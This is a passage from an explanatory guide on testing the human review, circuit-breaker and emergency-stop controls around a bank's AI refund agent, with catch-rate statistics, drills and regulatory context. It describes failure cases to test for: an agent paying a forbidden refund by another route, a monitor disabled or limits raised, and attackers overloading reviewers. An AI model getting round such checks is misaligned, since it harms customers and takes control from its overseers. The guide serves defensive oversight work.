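Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of seeded errors, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p at 0.8 and n at 60, the interval runs from about 68% to 88%. The 70% that the bank assumed when it set its review threshold is therefore plausible but not yet assured.

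If the reviewers had caught 49, the lower end would have been just above 70%, and the bank would have passed the test. Because one case can change the result, the test needs a larger sample. If the true catch rate is 80%, the bank needs about 150 seeded errors to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 70%. At 12 a day, that takes 13 working days.

The remaining uncertainty about the catch rate matters less for setting the review limit than for staffing the reviews. Under the cost rule, a catch rate of 68% means reviewing refunds above about £440, and a rate of 88% means reviewing those above about £340, and either limit is defensible. But across the same range, the number of wrong refunds that reviewers approve varies from 7 to 19 a day, which may affect how many people the bank hires or whether it asks for a second reviewer.

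The average can conceal a serious weakness. Suppose half of the 60 errors were forged receipts, of which reviewers caught 29, and half were overpaid partial claims, of which they caught 19. If four in five real errors concern partial claims, the catch rate for the real mix is 70% instead of 80%:

(0.8 × 19/30) + (0.2 × 29/30) = 0.70

The bank should avoid ranking its reviewers on so few seeded errors. A reviewer who catches 9 of her 12 has a true catch rate between about 47% and 91%. The three she missed are worth discussing with her, but her score is a weak basis for deciding her bonus.

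The tests also need to cover wrongful rejections, which seeded errors can't measure. A senior colleague has to recheck some of the refunds that reviewers rejected, and the queue should include some correct cases that look suspicious.

### Testing the queue at its busiest

The software can usually handle a busy hour easily. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues sent their system 40,040 requests at several levels of simultaneous use. None failed, and the system handled at least 320 requests a second at every level, while the bank's agent makes only one proposal every three seconds. The researchers didn't test long periods of continuous use. The bank should test this, because some faults appear only when memory or storage fills up.

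The reviewers need a harder test. The bank can recreate the hour in which an airline collapses and held cases double to 120. Reviewers who take four minutes per case should have about 45 left at the end of the hour. If 60 are left, they are taking five minutes per case. At that speed they can decide only as many cases as arrive in a normal hour, so the backlog would never clear without extra staff.

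If only 20 items are left, the reviewers have sped up to three minutes per item. They may be working more efficiently, or they may have stopped opening the receipts. The bank can tell only by seeding errors during busy hours as well. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, it needs about 80 seeded errors at normal load and another 80 at peak load. At 12 seeded errors per simulated peak hour, the peak-load test takes seven hours, preferably spread over different days.

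An attacker may create a busy period deliberately. Stephen T, in his submission to the Financial Stability Board, warns that criminals could send large numbers of harmless-looking requests until reviewers approve by reflex. The bank could simulate this in its peak test by filling an hour with genuine parking refunds and placing a few wrong ones near the end.

### Breaking things on purpose

Software engineers test reliability by switching off parts of a system to see whether the rest copes. For the dispute agent, most of this can happen in a separate copy that handles invented money. Useful faults to introduce include:

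- No reviewers. Every reviewer logs out for an hour. Held refunds should lapse unpaid, the claims should stay open, and a manager should get an alert that someone actually answers.
- Lost state. An engineer crashes the checking program while a refund is waiting, just after its approval, and again after the payment has gone out but before confirmation arrives. After each restart, an approved refund should reach the customer exactly once and an unapproved one not at all.
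- A dead monitor. An engineer switches off the software that calculates the average refund. If the breaker treats missing data as a normal reading, nobody will notice until the agent overpays. It should slow the agent and call a person. The engineer should also freeze the monitor on its last reading, which is harder to detect unless each reading carries a time.
- An altered limit. Somebody raises the breaker's limit without approval. Stephen T argues that a change to an agent's limits should be as easy to detect and trace as the agent exceeding them.
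- Another payment route. The agent proposes a forbidden refund as a goodwill credit, which the checking program should also refuse.

Removing whole controls can also reveal which ones the bank relies on. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues did this with 60,000 artificial cases. With every control in place, their system wrongly allowed none. It wrongly allowed 29% of all cases without the check for required evidence, 13% without the rule that sends unfamiliar actions to a person, and 9% without human review. Removing the check for contradictory evidence raised the rate to only 0.08%.

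The percentages depend on the mix of cases the researchers wrote, so they wouldn't transfer to a bank, but the method would. If the bank removes a control and the results don't change, either another control catches the same problems or the test cases include none for it to catch. The bank needs to find out which before deciding the control is unnecessary.

### Timed stop drills

A stop drill should begin with a problem, because in a real emergency someone has to notice the problem and decide whether to stop the system. At a bank, a tester might tell the shift manager that an update is doubling partial refunds. The bank then measures the time from her order to the halt. Before the first drill, the bank should write down the longest time it will accept.

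After the stop, a tester tries everything that Stephen T wants a stop to cover: the agent's credentials, active sessions and tool access, and any credentials it has passed to sub-agents. In each attempt, the tester requests a one-penny refund to the bank's own test account. The payment system should refuse every request, and a timeout counts as a failure.

The drill should include refunds that the stop might miss. Before it starts, engineers can schedule one refund for twenty minutes later, leave another in the review queue and give a third to a sub-agent. After the stop, a reviewer approves the held refund and an engineer restarts the server. If any of the three refunds goes out, the bank's stop doesn't block that route.

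Twenty drills without a failure may feel like proof, but they leave a lot of doubt. If each drill has the same independent chance of failing, the highest failure rate consistent with n clean drills, at 95% confidence, is:

Highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the stop works in all of 20 drills, its failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, or one in seven, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure. If the stop fails once in the first 20 drills, the upper limit rises to about 22%, and the bank would then need about 470 drills in total, with no further failures, to show the same.

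| Drills without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

At one a week, 300 drills would take almost six years. The bank can automate the technical part and run it every night in the test copy, which would bring the time for 300 runs down to about ten months. But if every run happens at 3 a.m. with no refunds in progress, 300 successes are weak evidence that a stop would work at noon. The tests should vary the load, the kind of stop and the jobs in progress. Drills with real managers can be less frequent, perhaps monthly before go-live and quarterly afterwards, and some should take place when the usual manager is away.

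After a failed test, engineers can reasonably keep counting the earlier successes only if the repair couldn't change the results of those tests. If they have rebuilt the way the bank revokes credentials, the count should start again.

### A shift without the agent

The fallback exercise follows the stop drill. For two hours, the bank works as if the agent were unavailable. It expects fixed rules to settle 720 claims an hour and reviewers to settle 75, leaving a backlog of 810 at the end. If the rules cover only half of claims instead of the planned 60%, the backlog will be 1,050. The bank can then improve the rules or warn more customers of a delay.

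The exercise should often fail the first time, because it is designed to find things that nobody wrote down. Reviewers may discover that only the agent could open the hotels' replies. The fixed rules may use the agent's credentials, so stopping the agent disables them too. Reviewers may also have forgotten, or never learned, how to reclaim money from a merchant.

The bank should finish by restarting the agent and feeding it the backlog, with the usual checks on each claim. A restart that floods the review queue or trips the breaker again is a failure even if the two hours went well.

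The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends using AI scenarios in such exercises to check that a firm's most important services can continue through severe but plausible disruption. It cites a scenario library kept by the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a British forum of firms and public authorities. In one scenario from the 2026 edition, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls, create staff accounts and commit fraud. At the example bank, such an attacker could log in as a reviewer and approve refunds. A drill that stopped only the dispute agent would leave that account open.

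### Letting the agent pay a few customers

Even after this testing, a bank should begin with only a few real payments. Lloyds Banking Group tried an AI financial assistant on thousands of its own staff, according to Bloomberg's *Barclays, Lloyds, UBS Among Banks Picked by UK FCA for AI Tests* (2026). Staff are easy to contact and compensate, but they know the bank's products better than most customers, so a bank also needs a trial with randomly chosen customers.

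The example bank could begin by letting the agent settle 1% of disputes, or 120 a day, and have someone read every refund soon after payment. The reading takes eight hours of work a day. After ten days, the bank has 1,200 checked refunds. If 24 are wrong, the error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.0%.

A rule that allows expansion only if the whole interval is below 3% would pass an agent with 24 errors or fewer. An agent whose true error rate is exactly 2% would pass only slightly more than half the time. Raising the limit to 3.5% would pass that agent nearly nine times in ten, but would also pass more agents that are somewhat worse. Before the trial begins, the bank should decide whether it would rather risk holding back a good agent or expanding a worse one.

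Written conditions might look like this:

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Widen from 1% to 10% of disputes | 1,200 checked refunds; error rate shown to be below 3.5%; no unexplained difference between customer groups; a successful stop drill within the last month |
| Widen from 10% to all disputes | The same conditions on a new sample; catch rate shown to be above 70% at full workload; a completed fallback exercise |
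| Stay at the present size | Too few cases to decide, or a mild problem with a known cause |
| Withdraw permission to pay | Any payment without a required approval; any failed stop; a repeated error that nobody can explain |

Managers should wait until the sample is complete before using the error rate to decide whether to widen the release. If they check it every evening and widen the release on the first good day, they will eventually do so because of chance. But the conditions for withdrawal should apply at all times.

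It also helps if the person judging the results didn't build the system. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends giving responsibility for monitoring after deployment to staff who weren't involved in design and development.

A small release is a weak test of the review queue. At 1% of disputes, only about six refunds a day would need a reviewer, and five people with so little work may examine each one more carefully than they would at full volume. The bank can keep the workload realistic by continuing to send reviewers the held cases from shadow mode.

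### What the tests can miss

Reviewers behave differently when they know they are being tested. The bank can tell them that the queue always contains some seeded errors, without saying when they appear or how many there are. Hiding the practice entirely would be unfair, and reviewers would soon find out. If the bank keeps seeding errors at the same low rate after go-live, test days will be no different from other days.

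The bank can also estimate the catch rate without planting errors. Suppose two people separately read the same 200 held refunds. The first finds 15 wrong, the second finds 12, and 9 appear on both lists. The first reader caught 9 of the 12 errors the second found, or 75%. This method uses real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to seed. But both readers may miss the same difficult cases, which would make 75% too high. If the seeded catch rate is much higher than this estimate, the seeded errors are probably too easy or too recognisable.

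Tests cover only the kinds of failure someone has thought of, but a few people hired to misuse the agent may find others. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests this kind of testing before and after deployment, including tests of how agents interact with each other. For example, an agent that handles disputes may behave well with people but badly with a customer's agent that keeps arguing indefinitely.

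The results also expire. The bank tested one version of the agent, with one set of reviewers and one season's disputes. Changes should lead to a new test of whatever they could affect:

- A new model, prompt or source of data: replay, then seeded errors, because a different model may make errors that are harder to see.
- A new tool or permission: deliberate faults and a stop drill.
- New triggers or limits: replay and a peak-load test.
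- A change to the payment system or the way the bank issues credentials: a stop drill.
- Several new reviewers, or a new screen for the existing ones: seeded errors.
- A real incident: whichever test should have predicted it, with the incident added to its cases.

A vendor may also change its model without warning. The bank can catch some of these changes by running a few hundred old disputes through the agent every night and comparing the answers. It should also repeat the main tests at fixed intervals, even when nothing seems to have changed. Trading firms, for example, must test their systems for high volumes once a year.

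Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose testing a change to the written rules by rerunning old cases and listing those that would be newly allowed, held or refused. This is more useful than reading the altered text, because a small edit can affect thousands of refunds. The bank also needs a record of the exact software, rules, settings and test cases behind each result. Without one, nobody can tell whether a catch rate fell because the reviewers got worse or because the errors got harder to spot.

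### What the law requires and what trials have published

The EU's AI Act requires testing of high-risk systems and places most of that duty on the provider. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before putting it on the market or into service, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The tests must help identify suitable ways to manage the system's risks and show that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. Article 17 requires written procedures for testing before, during and after development. The provider must also design the system for effective human oversight, so its tests should arguably cover whether people can override and stop the system, though the Act doesn't specify how many drills to run.

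Article 60 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets providers test certain high-risk systems on the public in real conditions before they go on the market. Providers need an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. A trial can last six months and be extended once by six more, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements.

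A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system, but it has no equally explicit duty to run tests like these. A provider can't measure whether five reviewers at a particular bank catch errors on a busy Friday, so a bank that relied entirely on the provider's tests would leave some of the most important questions unanswered.

Some financial regulators offer supervised trials. The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme gives firms what Towers (2026) calls a "structured but flexible space" to test AI services in real-world conditions with the regulator's support. Advai, an AI testing company, provides technical help. The first group started in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The second group, which began testing in April 2026, has eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS (FCA, 2026). Their projects include payments made by AI agents. Bloomberg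 reports that the second group's tests involve real customers in a controlled market setting.

Detailed results from the trials are not yet available, but the FCA will publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, according to its *FS25/5* (2025). The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives 20 brief case studies of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the trials. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes them as illustrative.

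National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the regulator found some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) says that others didn't adapt their monitoring when their systems changed, and that the regulator expects firms to stress-test AI systems and keep fallback options. These findings suggest that many firms would benefit from even a simple version of the programme above, but they don't show how often reviewers catch errors or how long it takes to stop a system.

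The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, has run a similar scheme since 2024. Banks test generative AI on a shared computing platform, and HKMA promises them early feedback from supervisors in its *Arrangement for the Second Cohort of Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2025). The first round had 10 banks and 15 uses of AI, and the second had 20 banks and 27 uses, according to Ren's *Hong Kong Monetary Authority picks second batch of banks, tech firms*.

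The authority published a report on the first round in October 2025, which HKMA (2025) says offers guidance on preparing data, adjusting models, evaluating their output and monitoring them. The results quoted in The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks* are time savings. For example, banks could prepare suspicious transaction reports 30% to 80% faster. A bank deciding whether to trust its review queue would also want to know how many errors those reports contained and how many of those errors people caught.

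The scheme's latest version is closer to the dispute agent because it concentrates on agents, including some that handle payments and insurance claims. HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, announced in August 2026, covers 36 projects from 30 financial institutions. The projects will also examine whether AI can oversee other AI systems while they run. Trials were due to begin later in 2026.

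Published tests of these controls at named firms seem to be rare. The Lloyds trial was a limited release, but Bloomberg's account gives no error rate. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is much closer to a seeded-error test, but it measured hired testers supervising a programming agent. The Financial Stability Board describes a failed developmental test but doesn't name the bank. Stephen T pointed out that the Board's draft contained no case study of a deactivation exercise, and suggested that even an invented one would help. He wanted it to follow an incident from detection, through the decision to stop the agent, to proof that the agent could no longer act.
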